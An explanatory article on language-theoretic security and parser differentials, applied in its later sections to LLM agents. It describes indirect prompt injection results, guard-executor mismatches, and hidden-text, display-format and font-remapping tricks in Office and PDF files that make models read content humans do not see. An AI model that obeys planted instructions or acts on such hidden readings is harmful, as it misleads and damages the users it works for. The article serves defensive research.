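# Language-theoretic security and parser differentials in the inputs of LLM applications

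## What does language-theoretic security say about handling input?

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an approach to computer security that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and the code that reads them as a recogniser for that language. Under this approach, a program should check an entire input against an exact definition before acting on any part of it. A group including the Dartmouth researcher Sergey Bratus, the privacy researcher Len Sassaman and the software engineer Meredith Patterson developed LangSec around 2010. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out the theory at length in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), a version of which appeared in the IEEE Systems Journal in 2013. A LangSec workshop has met twelve times since 2014 alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

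LangSec is a response to decades of attacks on programs that take input from strangers, such as web servers, PDF viewers and network drivers. Attackers break into these programs by sending bytes that the programmer did not expect. Programmers are usually told to be careful with input. According to LangSec, this advice means little until somebody has written down which inputs are valid, and for some formats no program can tell valid input from invalid in every case.

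### Languages, grammars and parsers

A formal language is a set of strings over some alphabet. For file formats and network messages, the alphabet is usually the 256 possible values of a byte. Valid PNG images form a language, and so do correctly written dates. Most such sets are too large to list, so people describe them with a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings belong to the language and what structure they have.

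A recogniser is a program that decides whether a string belongs to the language. A parser turns the string into a structure, usually a tree, that other code can use. Theorists define "recogniser" more strictly. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a 2026 survey by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, uses the word for any machine that accepts every string in the language, even if it runs forever on some strings outside it, and calls a machine that always gives an answer a "decider". Security writers mostly use "recogniser" to mean a decider.

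A recogniser can accept a string that its grammar parses in more than one way. Suppose a grammar's only rule is that an expression E is either E - E or a number. The string 5-3-1 then has two parse trees. Expanding the left-hand E into 5-3 groups the string as (5-3)-1, which equals 1, while expanding the right-hand E into 3-1 groups it as 5-(3-1), which equals 3. A grammar that gives some string more than one tree is ambiguous, and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous.

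This one is easy to repair by hand. Changing the rule to "E is E - number, or a number" keeps the same strings valid and leaves only the first tree. But another programmer, working alone, might write "E is number - E, or a number". That grammar is also unambiguous and accepts the same strings, but it gives 3. Each program is fine by itself, though if one checks a sum and the other pays it out, they can disagree about the amount.

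### How much power a language demands

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into classes by expressive power, and each class corresponds to a kind of machine. Recognising a regular language takes only a fixed amount of memory. That is enough for a date or a web address, but brackets nested to arbitrary depth need a stack. The machine pushes a symbol onto the stack at each opening bracket and pops one off at each closing bracket. A language is context-free if a machine with one stack can recognise it, and deterministic context-free if the machine can do so without ever guessing its next move. Context-sensitive languages need working memory proportional to the length of the input, and unrestricted languages need a Turing machine, a theoretical model of a general-purpose computer.

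A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly in every case and always finishes. As the classes grow, fewer questions are.

| Class | Machine | Can a program always tell whether a string belongs? | Can a program always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed memory | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | One stack, no guessing | Yes, in time proportional to length | Yes |
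| Context-free | One stack, with guessing | Yes, in roughly cubic time | No |
| Context-sensitive | Memory in proportion to the input | Yes, but possibly in exponential time | No |
| Unrestricted | Turing machine | No | No |

The "yes" for deterministic context-free languages in the last column is a hard result that Géraud Sénizergues proved only in 1997. It covers determinism, which Sassaman and colleagues conflated with unambiguity in 2011. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, but some languages with unambiguous grammars are not deterministic. Even-length palindromes, for example, have a simple unambiguous grammar, but a machine with one stack has to guess where the middle of each palindrome is.

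Real formats don't fit the scheme neatly. Lucas and colleagues place web addresses among the regular languages and JSON, the common text format for structured data, among the context-free ones. PNG, ZIP, HTTP/1.1 requests and the encoding used in security certificates all fall outside the context-free class, mostly because they contain length fields. For example, a format might require a number followed by that many letters, so that "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" is not. No context-free grammar can express this rule when the number has no upper limit. PDF fits even less well because its tables point to byte offsets elsewhere in the file and it can carry JavaScript.

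Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that most of these formats are technically finite, because a 32-bit length field has a largest value, and that every finite language is regular. A recogniser could in principle look the input up in a table, but the table would have more entries than the universe has atoms. A format's class is therefore better read as a guide to building the parser sensibly than as a mathematical fact about the files. In practice, length fields can still be parsed in time proportional to the input's length, using the calc-regular languages, a class that theorists introduced in 2017.

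### Shotgun parsers and weird machines

Most programs check their input, but programmers tend to add the checks wherever they happen to think of them. LangSec writers use the term "shotgun parser" for input checking that is scattered through a program and mixed with processing, so that the program acts on input it has not fully checked. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the message, and its state is hard to predict.

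Designers write a program's code for the states they expect it to be in. Invalid input that gets past the checks can put the program into a state nobody planned, and further input can move it from there into others. An attacker who learns which bytes cause which state changes can chain them together, so that the input acts as a program and fragments of the victim's own code act as its instructions. The resulting unintended computer is called a weird machine. LangSec (2026), in the call for its latest workshop, put the idea more generally, saying that any software that processes inputs is an interpreter and the inputs are its programs.

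How much real insecurity does this account for? In 2016 Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, tried to count. They named seven kinds of error:

- shotgun parsing
- input-handling code with more computing power than its job needs
- an input language beyond the deterministic context-free class
- differing interpretations of the same language
- an incomplete specification
- a field that does double duty
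- the processing of input that is plainly invalid

They then reviewed all 47 vulnerabilities with public identifiers from January 2015 to June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. Most of the remaining 12 concerned cryptography itself or the timing of parallel operations.

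The percentage is rough because the paper applies its own taxonomy, in hindsight and to a single library. The paper attributes none of the 47 flaws to a language beyond the deterministic context-free class, which weakens part of its own case, although it adds that OpenSSL is not immune to such flaws. On this evidence, checking input first and rejecting bad input would have prevented many of the flaws, but LangSec's most distinctive advice, about complexity classes, would have prevented none.

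### When two programs must agree

The case for simple languages rests more on how different programs read the same input. A parser differential occurs when two readers derive different structures or meanings from the same input, as the two subtraction programs above do. Large systems consist of parts that different people wrote, and very often one part checks a message while another acts on it. The check is useful only if both parts interpret the message the same way.

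Android had a parser differential in how it installed apps, which arrive as signed ZIP archives. A Java parser verified the signed contents, and a C++ parser extracted the files for installation. In one of the resulting flaws, the verifier read a length as a signed integer, so a large enough value became negative and the verifier looked for the data in the wrong place. An attacker could make the phone verify one set of bytes and install another. The eventual remedy included using the same parser for both steps.

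An algorithm can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars define the same language (see the last column of the table). No such algorithm can exist for context-free grammars in general, so no tool can correctly compare every pair. Momot and colleagues give this as their first reason for limiting input languages to the deterministic context-free class.

The theorem supports that advice less firmly than LangSec writing often suggests. It rules out a general method, but a proof may still be possible for two particular grammars. Momot and colleagues concede that Sénizergues' algorithm is hardly practical for software developers. Also, the theorem concerns grammars, while most parsers in use are hand-written programs. For arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out any general check of what they accept, however simple the format, which is a good reason to generate parsers from grammars.

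Security requires parsers to build the same tree from the same input, so accepting the same strings is not enough. The two subtraction grammars would pass a test of language equality and still return 1 and 3. Lucas and colleagues point out that it is decidable whether two context-free grammars assign the same tree structures, even though it is undecidable whether they define the same language. The cap therefore makes sense as a rule of thumb for designers, but few people could use it to verify a finished system.

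Language-theoretic security also warns against fixing a program that handles its input badly by putting a filter in front of it to catch dangerous messages. The filter has to work out how the program would interpret each message, so it needs an equivalent parser, including the same bugs. Sassaman and colleagues argued that this merely turns an input-checking problem into an equivalence problem, "hardly an improvement in the long run". Their objection holds for complicated formats but seems too harsh for simple ones, where an exact match is possible.

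### The X.509 certificates

Parser differentials became well known through a case involving X.509, the format of the certificates behind secure websites. A site's operator sends a request containing the site's name to a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust. The authority reads the name, checks that the applicant controls that site, and signs a certificate. Later, a visitor's browser reads the name from the certificate and compares it with the site it has reached. At least two pieces of software therefore parse the same name, and the system is reliable only if they read it the same way.

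*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that certificate authorities' software and browsers often read the same certificate differently. When a certificate listed several names, OpenSSL, which many authorities used, returned only the first, Microsoft's library accepted all of them, and Firefox's accepted only the last. Another difference came from the numeric label that marks a field as the site's name. The format doesn't limit the size of the numbers in that label, and Microsoft's library let very large ones wrap round to small ones, so a browser could read a field as the site's name after the authority had skipped it as unknown. Finally, some software records a string's length and some reads until a zero byte, so the two kinds read different names when a name had a zero byte in the middle.

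In each case, an attacker could apply for a certificate for an obscure site they owned, and some browsers would accept that certificate as proof that the attacker was a bank. The signature did not prevent this, because nobody had altered any bytes. Momot and colleagues report that the study demonstrated more than 20 differentials.

According to Sassaman (2011), in the mailing-list post *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, the main affected companies fixed most of the encoding problems before the August 2009 talk that announced them. The paper appeared at the Financial Cryptography conference in 2010. Sassaman considered the method, parse tree differential analysis, more important than the findings. A tester gives two implementations the same input in the same state, writes out the tree that each derives, and lists the differences. Every difference indicates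 either a mistake or a place where the specification left implementers a choice. The method works on formats of any complexity but, like all testing, can't show that no disagreements remain.

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, traces examples from before the X.509 work back to web-shop software in 2000 and Internet Explorer in 2003, when one part of the browser displayed one site's address while another part fetched a page from a different site. In several of the survey's cases, two parsers accepted an invalid input that both should have rejected, and interpreted it differently. This corrects the usual picture of a parser differential, in which two parsers build different trees from a valid input. Rejecting the invalid inputs would have prevented those failures without any proof that the parsers were equivalent.

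### The prescriptions

LangSec's advice can be summarized as six rules. The last appears less often in LangSec writing than the others but follows from the same concern about agreement.

1. Define the input language. Somebody has to write down which inputs are valid, preferably as a grammar, with the meaning, permitted content, length and place of every field. The language of an application is usually far narrower than its format. Hardly any program that reads JSON wants all of JSON, so Momot and colleagues ask for a complete schema as well. Whatever the definition leaves open, implementers will settle differently, and repeated keys in a JSON object are a familiar instance.

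2. Keep the language as simple as the task allows. Sassaman and colleagues regard computing power in input-handling code as a privilege, which a designer should grant as sparingly as any other. A language that a regular expression can fully check is best. Where data must nest, the validity of each element should depend only on what encloses it, never on something elsewhere in the document. CBCL, a language for messages between software agents, applies the deterministic context-free cap to everything the agents send.

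3. Recognise the input fully before processing it. The code that checks should do nothing else, and a reader of the program should be able to point to the line where checking ends and work begins.

4. Reject what does not conform. That rules out dropping the bad part of a message and keeping the rest, or supplying an end marker that the sender left out. Momot and colleagues blame this sort of helpful repair for the long record of attacks through PDF and Flash files. If a faulty but important client has to keep working, they would rather change the specification so that it covers what the client sends.

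5. Make all endpoints parse alike. The surest way is to share one parser, or to generate every parser from one grammar. Dejector, a tool from 2005, shows both the method and its price. It guards a database against injected commands by cutting the database's own grammar down to the rules that an application's known-good queries need. Rival tools used some other grammar of the query language, which left gaps between what they approved and what the database ran. Dejector closes the gap, but it is tied to one exact revision of the database's parser.

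6. Write output in one canonical form, meaning a single permitted way to write each value, so that equal values have identical bytes. Ali and Smith count differing canonical forms among the root causes of differentials: two web servers that tidy up an address by different rules can end up with different addresses. Had browsers and authorities insisted on one way to write the numbers in a certificate's labels, they would have had fewer variants to disagree about.

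An input that the parser accepts can still be harmful. A well-formed payment order, for example, can be fraudulent. Momot and colleagues leave signature and checksum verification until after the parser has accepted the message. Signatures do not replace parsing either, as the certificate example shows.

Full checking also takes time. J Peter Brady and Sean Smith say in a 2026 LangSec workshop paper that validation at every function boundary adds enough overhead to deter adoption. Their tool reduces this overhead by tracking which values a function passes on unchanged, since those don't need a second check.

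### The quarrel over robustness

The fourth rule conflicts with the robustness principle, one of the best-known maxims in network engineering. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet specifications, gave the advice in 1980, and a 1989 standard repeated it as "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". The advice was sensible because the specifications were imperfect and different people were writing the software. If their programs had disconnected at every small fault, the network might never have started working.

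The security objection is that a liberal receiver has to guess, and two liberal receivers may guess differently. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) proposed new wording: "Be definite about what you accept." They offered it as a stricter reading of Postel, not a repeal. The 1980 text tolerates technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear", and they argued that no message is clear by itself, because a reader must know which other messages it could be mistaken for. They also defended one of the 1989 standard's examples of tolerance, that software should not break when it receives an unknown error code. An error code has a fixed length, so an unknown value does not affect how the rest of the message is read, whereas a damaged length field changes how everything after it is read.

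Internet engineers came to accept part of this argument. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) reconsidered the robustness principle for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical design work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They are mainly concerned with compatibility, and they argue that tolerance eventually destroys it. When a faulty program goes into use and other programs tolerate its fault, nobody fixes it. Every new program must then tolerate the same fault to work with the old one, and in time the fault becomes an unwritten part of the standard.

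One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection whenever a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, which the specification allowed. Client developers had to learn of the bug and arrange their messages to avoid triggering it.

Thomson and Schinazi see two stable states. Newcomers have to fix their mistakes before anything works if most existing software is strict, but they have to copy its leniency if most of it is lenient. Thomson and Schinazi recommend the strict state, with clear error messages and actively maintained specifications, and call this attitude "virtuous intolerance".

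One objection is that strictness breaks things that work. If a program rejects input that competing programs accept, its users will think it is defective, whoever is at fault. Thomson and Schinazi grant much of this. They limit their advice to software that people can update, which excludes some devices. They accept that strictness shuts out some participants, and even that this is its purpose. They also warn that it can fragment a protocol, which may do more harm than the sloppiness did. The Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some in the IETF doubted how widely the guidance applies, and the document is informational and sets no standard.

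One of their cases suggests a compromise between the two sides. BGP is the protocol networks use to exchange information about the routes they offer. Its specification once required a router to reset the whole session on receiving a malformed update. Many implementers ignored the rule because a single bad message, perhaps passed along from a distant network, would have cut off a neighbour entirely. Many routers instead treated the affected route as withdrawn. In 2015 a new specification adopted that practice and defined exactly what a router must do for each kind of error. The new rule is more lenient and also more definite, since routers that follow it respond to the same bad message in the same way.

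## Where does an LLM application parse what it reads and writes?

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. An LLM application surrounds the model with ordinary software that gives it files and acts on what it writes. Many of these applications are agents. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model selected), and puts the results into the next prompt.

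### From a spreadsheet to a payment

Suppose a manager opens a supplier's spreadsheet, finds the total reasonable and asks an agent to pay it. The request passes through seven stages.

| Stage | What it does | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Converts a file or page into text | The cells of the sheet, written out row by row |
| Chat template | Joins the messages from the developer, the user, the tools and the model into one sequence | The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the manager's request and the rows, with markers between them |
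| Tokeniser | Splits the sequence into tokens, short fragments of text that the model handles as numbers | A list of numbers |
| Model | Generates tokens that continue the sequence | Text asking for a payment |
| Output parser | Turns that text into a tool call, which gives a function's name and its arguments, usually in JSON | A call to the payment function, with an account and an amount |
| Guard | Decides whether the call may run | Approval, if the amount is within the firm's limit |
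| Executor | Runs the call | A payment and a receipt |

The receipt becomes a new message in the conversation, and the cycle starts again at the chat template. An agent may repeat it many times for one request. Whatever a tool returns becomes input for the model, including text that strangers may have written, such as a web page or an email.

Nearly every stage of an LLM application parses something. The extractor parses the file, and the output parser, guard and executor may each parse the model's JSON with a different library. Unlike these components, the model accepts any text, and nobody has written a grammar that specifies how it interprets that text.

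*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), a study of office documents, divides text extraction into three decisions. Selection is deciding which parts of a file to read, such as whether to include a hidden sheet. Interpretation is deciding whether to apply display rules, such as a currency format. Serialisation is deciding the order in which to write out items arranged in two dimensions, such as text boxes on a slide. Most applications extract text. They could instead turn each page into an image for a model that accepts images, but Li puts the cost at roughly a hundred times higher.

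Chat assistants use extraction software that their makers do not document. Coding agents often have no fixed extractor, because the model writes a script that calls a document library, and the library may be different next time. This makes the LangSec rule that all endpoints should parse alike hard to follow, since nobody knows in advance which parser will run.

### Instructions inside the data

Conventional programs separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lists type systems, call boundaries, input validation and access checks among the ways they do this. An agent's system prompt may state which parts of the input to trust, but the model receives both that statement and the untrusted parts as text.

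In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants hostile instructions in content, such as a document or web page, that a model reads while working for a user, who is often the victim. In a direct one, the user types the instructions. NIST attributes indirect prompt injection to the way LLMs combine the channels for data and instructions. An email might, for example, lead an agent to forward private messages to a stranger or leave an urgent deadline out of a summary.

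*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

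Contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers rarely can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are per attempt, and they stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated, so an attacker who could try hundreds of times would have a fair chance of succeeding even against the most resistant model.

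OpenAI's later results for its GPT-5.6 models suggest that how an attack reaches the model matters a good deal. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those in content the agent was processing. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

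Indirect prompt injection can work without a parser differential. The manager, the extractor and the model could all read a planted instruction the same way, and the harm would come from the model obeying it. A differential can hide the instruction from people and programs that might have caught it. A differential can also do damage when the file contains no instruction.

### Three kinds of disagreement

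Three kinds of parsing disagreement matter for an agent: those between a person and the model, between a filter and the model, and between a guard and the executor.

A person and a model usually read the same file through different software. In Li's example, a budget spreadsheet stores its total as 1,000,000 but uses a common number format that displays figures in thousands, so Excel shows $1,000 while widely used extractors pass the stored number to the model. If the supplier's spreadsheet worked this way, the manager would approve $1,000 and the agent would ask to pay $1,000,000. The firm's payment limit might well stop that payment, but it would not catch a false figure of a plausible size.

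Detectors of malicious code or instructions are unlikely to flag such a file, because it is valid and contains neither. It doesn't need hidden text either. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) catalogues 21 ways Office applications and extractors diverge, and several of them work with visible content.

Harm occurs when someone bases a decision on a reading that the human reviewer never saw. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's answer, since anyone who compared the answer with the displayed page could spot the difference. This separation already exists in recruitment, where some job applicants submit résumés with hidden text that only the AI screener reads. Once a firm adds a document to a searchable collection, the document can also affect answers to employees who have never opened it.

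A filter is a program that screens content before the model reads it. If the two interpret the content differently, the filter may pass something that the model then takes as an instruction, and the operator will believe the content is safe. Sassaman and colleagues object that a filter needs a parser equivalent to the protected program's. This is harder to achieve for an LLM than for a PDF viewer, because an exact match would have to reproduce the model's own reading of prose, which no specification describes. Many proposed defences use a second LLM as the filter, but that LLM also interprets the content in its own way.

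Disagreements between guard and executor most resemble the certificate and Android cases. The guard reads and approves one call, but the executor runs another, perhaps a deletion instead of a harmless search, and no later check can catch the mistake before it takes effect. NIST's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* records a flaw of this type in a code library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The library ignored capitalisation in field names, which could have let messages get past an inspecting program. The guard may also be a person who clicks "approve". The summary on the screen is then another reading of the call, and it can also differ from what runs.

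### The argument from structured outputs and tools

In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), Max von Hippel of the startup Benchify and Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing urged LangSec researchers to take up AI. Developers could try to align models, so that they understand and pursue what people want, but von Hippel and Miyazono doubt that alignment will arrive in time. People could instead review every output, but the two researchers expect outputs to become too complex for that. The remaining option is to state objective properties that an output must have and check for them.

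One place an LLM application parses text is in structured output, where a developer asks the model for JSON or XML of a fixed shape so that other code can use it. Programmers tend to extend the parsers for this output piecemeal, as customers ask for features, and to run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker who can influence the model's input may get the model to write text that exploits a bug in the parser, so the parser has to handle any text safely. Unusually for a parser, it should also produce error messages clear enough to send back to the model for another attempt when parsing fails.

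The other feature is tool use. A tool often runs on the same server as the rest of the application, with the server's access. Some applications pass the model's database queries to the database unchanged. Von Hippel and Miyazono propose first making each query conform to a predefined safe sublanguage, much as Dejector did for ordinary web applications in 2005. They also want enforceable policies, such as that a query tool never deletes data. Where such policies are too hard to enforce, they suggest running the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that might hold only a temporary copy of the database.

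Maitai, a company that hosts and routes LLMs, analysed its customers' traffic for the paper to show how common structured outputs and tool calls are. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap, so roughly half used one or the other. The paper doesn't give the period or the number of requests. Maitai also sells help with structured outputs, so its customers may use them more than most.

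The paper's other evidence is a survey of five founders of startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Four of them used structured outputs or special-purpose languages, and four had security concerns. The paper calls the sample "anecdotal at best", and five people from a single investor's network can't represent the industry. Only one founder had developed a custom parser, which fits the paper's argument poorly because it suggests that most of these firms relied on shared libraries. A bug in a shared library would affect more applications, but maintainers would have to fix it only once.

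Regardless of these numbers, model output is untrusted input to the program that receives it, and the LangSec rules apply to it as they do to any other message. NIST similarly advises designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output. Developers can also control the form of the output, for instance by constraining which tokens the model may generate.

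Still, the paper's argument is narrower than its title. Both challenges it describes arise after the model has written something, so they concern the last three stages in the table. It covers the files and text that enter the model mainly through one example, in which hidden Unicode characters in configuration files led coding assistants to write malicious code. Von Hippel and Miyazono rightly describe this as a case where a person and a machine interpret the same text differently, but they do not pursue it. The omission matters because a flawless output parser would accept the million-dollar payment. The call is well formed, the function exists and the amount is a number. A policy could cap the amount, but no check on the call alone can establish that the amount matches the figure the manager saw.

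### What the LangSec workshop has done since

Von Hippel and Miyazono knew of only one earlier study that examined LLMs from a LangSec perspective, a 2024 framework called TEAIS for testing how well models perform. By May 2026, AI had a larger place at the LangSec workshop, whose published programme includes a panel on "LangSec and AI for formal methods", the use of AI in mathematical proofs about software. The panel's announcement included the questions "Can AI help LangSec? Can LangSec help AI?" and another about how AI might relate to weird machines.

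In 2025, von Hippel and Miyazono considered it an open question whether AI could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. A year later, Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg told the workshop that LLMs had become ubiquitous in generating proofs about programs, and that writing the specifications was now the bottleneck. Vanegue's team had also tried using LLMs to write specifications for several million lines of open-source code. One risk is that a specification inferred from the code will describe the code's bugs as correct behaviour.

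Two of the workshop's six papers applied LangSec to AI systems. Hugo O'Connor's *CBCL* (2026) describes its language as the first protocol for agent communication built on LangSec principles from the ground up. The other, by Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas of Columbia University, is about pickle, a Python file format that developers often use to save machine-learning models. A pickle file contains instructions for a small virtual machine, so model-sharing sites scan uploaded files for malicious instructions.

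Applegate and Kellas wrote a grammar for the pickle format, which has no specification, and used it to generate files and compare how three Python modules handled them. They found 14 discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This is a filter disagreement in which the second reader is the program that loads the file, rather than the model. None of the six papers examined the documents or web pages that a model reads.

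## Why can a model read a different document from the one a person sees?

An Office document or a PDF describes a page, and the words are only part of that description. Word, Excel or a PDF viewer works through the whole description to draw the page. A text extractor needs only the words, so it skips much of the rest. The two programs can therefore produce different documents from the same valid file, even when both work as their makers intended.

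How much the text a model reads can differ from what a person sees depends on the file format. Li sees little room for difference in plain text or CSV, apart from invisible characters, because a viewer displays the stored characters. Web pages allow more difference because their styling can hide text, and Office files allow the most.

### How an Office file becomes a page

Since 2007, Word, Excel and PowerPoint have saved files by default in Office Open XML, a format whose specification is more than 5,000 pages long. Each file is a ZIP archive of XML documents, called parts, and lists of the links between them. The body of a Word document is in one part, while its headers, footers, footnotes, comments and styles are in others. Text can also appear where few readers would look, such as in a picture's description or a shape's name.

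The spreadsheet in the payment example stores its million-dollar total and the rule for displaying it in different parts of the file. The cell holds the number and a reference to a style, and the style points to the format that displays figures in thousands. Excel follows both references and displays $1,000, while an extractor that reads only the cell returns 1,000,000.

The same format could also cause a misreading in an honest file. If a heading on the sheet reads "in thousands", a person understands that $1,000 means a million dollars. A model that receives the stored number, 1,000,000, beside the same heading might well interpret it as a billion.

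Li gave such a cell to seven extractors, and six returned the stored number. Only Apache Tika, an open-source converter, applied the format. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* tested other kinds of display rule, and in those tests Tika returned the stored value like the rest.

A spreadsheet cell with a formula also stores the result of its last calculation. Excel recalculates when it opens the file, but an extractor without a formula engine returns the saved result, even if it is out of date or somebody has altered it. All eight spreadsheet extractors in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* returned the saved result.

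Other markup controls visibility. A user can hide a row, a column or a whole sheet in a spreadsheet, or mark text as hidden in Word. Office doesn't show this content by default, but many extractors return it along with everything else, without indicating that it was hidden.

For slides, the specification doesn't define a reading order. PowerPoint stores each text box with its coordinates and lists the boxes in drawing order, which determines only which box lies on top. A person takes the reading order from the layout, while an extractor has to apply its own rule. Li tried five extractors on a slide with four boxes in two plain rows. They produced three different orders, and only Docling matched the order in which a person would read. On another test slide, extraction turned "Contractor indemnifies Client" into "Client indemnifies Contractor", even though every word was visible and none was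 lost. In LangSec terms, the specification is incomplete, and each implementer has completed it independently.

### How PDF separates drawing from text

A PDF page consists mainly of drawing commands. To show a word, the file supplies a series of character codes, a font and a position. The PDF viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the shape it finds there, called a glyph. Drawing a glyph doesn't require any information about which letter it represents.

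A text extractor has to work out which character each code in a PDF represents. If the font includes a table that maps codes to characters, the extractor uses it. Otherwise, it may infer the character from the glyph's name or, failing that, treat the code itself as the character. The PDF standard does not require the table to match the shapes drawn on the page. Authors can also attach replacement text to a passage, chiefly for screen readers, and some extractors return that text instead of the words on the page. The designers had good reasons to separate drawing from text recovery, since people need to search documents in unusual fonts or have them read aloud.

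Security researchers exploited this separation well before language models read PDFs. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) misled three kinds of online service with fonts whose shapes did not match their characters. An author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer in a reproduction of one conference's assignment system. A student could get copied text past Turnitin, a plagiarism detector. The search engines Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed documents under words that readers would not see in them, though the attack failed against Google. The services relied on extracted text because optical character recognition (OCR), which reads characters from an image of the page, took too much computing.

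Liu and Ming (2026) studied this problem for language models in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* and defined what a faithful extraction must achieve. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in a document D, and let Xₑ(D) be the set of claims in the text that an extractor e produces from D.

- Extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
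- Extraction is complete if Xₑ(D) omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if including, omitting or contradicting it changes the facts in a correct summary or the answer to a question. A hidden sentence that reaches the model makes extraction unsound, and a lost footnote can make it incomplete. The million-dollar total makes it both unsound and incomplete, because the false figure has replaced the visible one.

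These definitions are looser than a LangSec theorist would like. They concern claims and tasks, so the same output can be sound for one question and unsound for another, and no parser can check either property by comparing two parse trees. But under a stricter definition, nearly every extractor would fail because of harmless differences in spacing or line breaks.

### What extractors expose and what they drop

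To find out which parts of a file extractors read, Li placed a unique marker string in each location, or "channel", where an Office file can hold text. Li then ran ten widely used extractors, searched their output for the markers and compared the results with what a person sees when the usual application displays the file. Every extractor differed from this human view in at least one channel, and 31 channels differed for at least one extractor. In 19 of those channels the extractor exposed text that a person cannot see, and in the other 12 it dropped visible text.

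The count depends on which view represents what a person sees. For presentations, Li uses the slide show, so speaker notes count as hidden. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* uses the editing window and leaves speaker notes out of its catalogue, because PowerPoint displays them in a separate area of that window.

PowerPoint extractors mostly expose too much content, while Word extractors mostly omit content. Li's counts for Word show the trade-off between these two errors.

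| Extractor | Hidden channels exposed | Visible channels dropped |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 6 |
| unstructured | 1 | 6 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 |
| Apache Tika | 3 | 1 |

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* warns that an extractor can look safe simply because it reads so little. The paper counts only unwanted text, and by that measure python-docx looks like the safest choice for Word, since it returned one of the eight kinds tested. But Li's figures show that python-docx also misses headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. One of Li's test files is a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. A summary made without the footer can be accurate in every sentence and still omit that limit, the number that matters most. A developer who switches to an extractor with better coverage, however, may let in more hidden text.

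Liu and Ming used a machine-readable model of the PDF standard to generate test files in 532 groups. In 72 groups, open-source PDF programs extracted different text from the same file. After merging cases with the same cause, they had 25 distinct gaps between the page and its extracted text, in four families.

| Family | Gaps | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares text for a code or passage that differs from the shapes on the page |
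| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that its position, size, transparency or a covering object keeps out of sight |
| Reading order | 3 | The drawing commands come in a different order from the one in which a person reads the columns |
| Font decoding | 8 | The font lacks information about its characters, and extractors guess differently |

Only the second family involves hidden text. Fourteen of the gaps had no close counterpart in earlier attacks on language models through PDFs.

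Liu and Ming then ran the files through 16 PDF programs and conversion services. Each gap produced a mismatch in at least one of them, and all 16 had at least one mismatch. Ten of these programs can both draw a page and extract its text, so Liu and Ming could compare each program's extracted text with the page it drew. Adobe Acrobat did best, but its text still differed from its page for nine of the 25 gaps. In PDFium, an open-source engine, the two differed for 22.

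Sharing one parser, as LangSec advises, helps here only if the person and the model also use it to interpret the file in the same way. The format itself provides two ways to interpret a file, so they could use the same program and still get different documents.

### From extracted text to wrong answers

A model might notice that something was wrong with the text, or receive the page in some other form, so Li tested finished products in October 2026: the chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the coding agents Codex, Claude Code, Antigravity and GitHub Copilot CLI. Li ran each of five scenarios ten times on each of the eight systems, for a total of 400 trials. None of the files contained an instruction to the model. An attack counted as successful if the answer was based on the false reading and didn't mention any discrepancy.

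The attacks succeeded in 64% of trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one scenario. The mismatch between stored and displayed values succeeded most often, at 88%. The rate was 65% for hidden claims, 61% for hidden fragments that extraction joins to a visible word, 58% for dropped footers, and 50% for reversed reading order.

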